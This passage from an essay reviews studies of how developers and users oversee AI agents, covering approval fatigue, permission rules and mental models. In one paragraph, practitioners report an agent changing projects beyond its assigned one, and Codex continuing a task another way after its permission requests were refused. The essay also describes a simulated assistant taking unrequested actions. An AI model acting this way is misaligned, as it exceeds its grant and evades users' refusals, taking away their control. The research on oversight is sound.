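Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, all of whom used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, using four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
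|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests don't cover the defect |
| Skim the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd | The error looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognize a mistake |

Each shortcut depends on a belief about the agent, so it is evidence about the developer's mental model. The first resembles the reasoning of people who accepted Magentic-UI's wrong answers because the process looked sensible. A developer using the second would have missed all the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because the faulty programs had passed the automatic checks.

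But a developer may use a shortcut without fully believing in it. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes "on a tangent", but reading every line takes a long time. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Interviews can't show how many mistakes got through in either case.

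### The case for better mental models

The strongest evidence that better mental models help comes from what people do before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers with a coherent picture of an agent plan better. These developers know which tasks need only a brief instruction and which need a detailed explanation, and they break large jobs into pieces they can test separately.

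In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked on their own projects with agents, then analyzed discussions on Reddit. Developers concentrated their effort on planning, had other agents do some of the checking, and turned corrections they often repeated into reusable instructions. With these instructions, developers used their knowledge of past failures to prevent new ones, much as the StarCraft players did when they drew enemies away from the area where their agent failed.

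Knowing what an agent can access has a similar advantage. A programmer who knows that .gitignore doesn't hide files from the agent can move the passwords out of the project folder. After that one step, the passwords stay out of reach however many actions the agent takes, and nobody has to keep watch.

An agent can stay within limits of this kind and still do things its user didn't want. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task in some other way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Anyone who sets limits therefore needs to know that an agent may try another way to do a task when a request is denied.

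Neither the interviews nor the observations compared people with better and worse mental models. Developers who plan carefully may also be better programmers, so these studies can't show how much their understanding of agents helps them supervise the work.

### The case that informed overseers will still fail

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, they also lose the skills they need to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents could get worse too, because tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve.

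Mitchell and colleagues see better explanations and logs as only part of the answer, because a reader must be alert to use them and no display can make up for a job that consists of approving things all day. They want agents to interrupt people only for decisions that need human judgment, and to group related actions so that people can review them together. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and ensure that reviewers have no stake in the output being approved.

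These proposals are compatible with teaching people about AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training in what kinds of errors to expect. They don't dispute that understanding helps, but they doubt that it is enough. They argue for a position and report no new experiment, and some of their evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration or skill.

A small study suggests that people may not use what they know. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews with 15 software professionals, 14 of whom then did a coding task with an agent. The interviews may have prompted participants to think about security, but most did not address it during the task.

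Sometimes users understand an agent but have no way to act on what they know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that for 5 of the 30 agents it examined, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing. These users lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which only the developer can give them.

### Does asking people less often help?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed multiple answers, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

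That figure doesn't show that users are careless, because if 95% of the requests are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 95% of them. Judging how well users oversee the agent requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they approve.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling. One group had to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set rules for four kinds of action,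 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Asked about every action | Asked when a model flagged an action | Asked according to their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who were asked about every action could tell unrequested actions from those the task required fairly well. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions but only 6% of the required ones, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8.

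The number of requests does not seem to have been the main problem, since the other two groups should then have done better. People in the second group had almost half as many requests as those in the first and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. However, this was a weak test of approval fatigue, because handling 18 requests in a few minutes is very different from approving requests at work for months.

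People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, although the rules were meant to spare them from making the same decision repeatedly. When asked, they usually approved. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without further attention, as intended. Part of the difference between the groups may have come from recruitment, because Yan assigned some people to the rules group later, without randomization. Some approvals were reasonable. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many travelers would want.

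The experiments therefore only partly support the view that design can improve oversight when understanding does not. Two sensible designs, Yan's rules and Magentic-UI's list of requirements and assumptions, did not help people catch more problems. A design that stops an agent from accessing something is more likely to work, but someone has to know that the limit is needed.

### What happens as users gain experience

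Most people in these experiments had little experience with the agent they supervised, unlike many people who use agents at work. Respondents to the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants thought that with more time they could learn the agent's capabilities and focus their checking accordingly.

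It isn't clear whether experience with an agent makes people complacent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Yu and colleagues likewise found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it as they gained experience. Both results could reflect complacency or people learning where they can trust an agent. Experienced users don't relax equally about everything, since 77% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

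The evidence of skill loss is also indirect. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood an agent's code less well than their own, and one had trouble even changing a font size. But developers can be unfamiliar with a particular piece of code on their first day of using an agent, without having become worse programmers.

None of these studies tracked the same people's mental models, programming skill and error-catching over time. Researchers could randomly give some new users of a coding agent a lesson on its limits, with practice, then follow everyone for six months. They would occasionally plant a request that looked harmful but could do no real damage. At the beginning and end, they would test how well everyone could predict the agent's failures and program without AI. If people who had the lesson still predicted failures well after six months but approved more of the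 planted requests, that would support Mitchell and colleagues. If they continued to catch more of the requests than people without the lesson, that would be good evidence that understanding an agent helps people supervise it.
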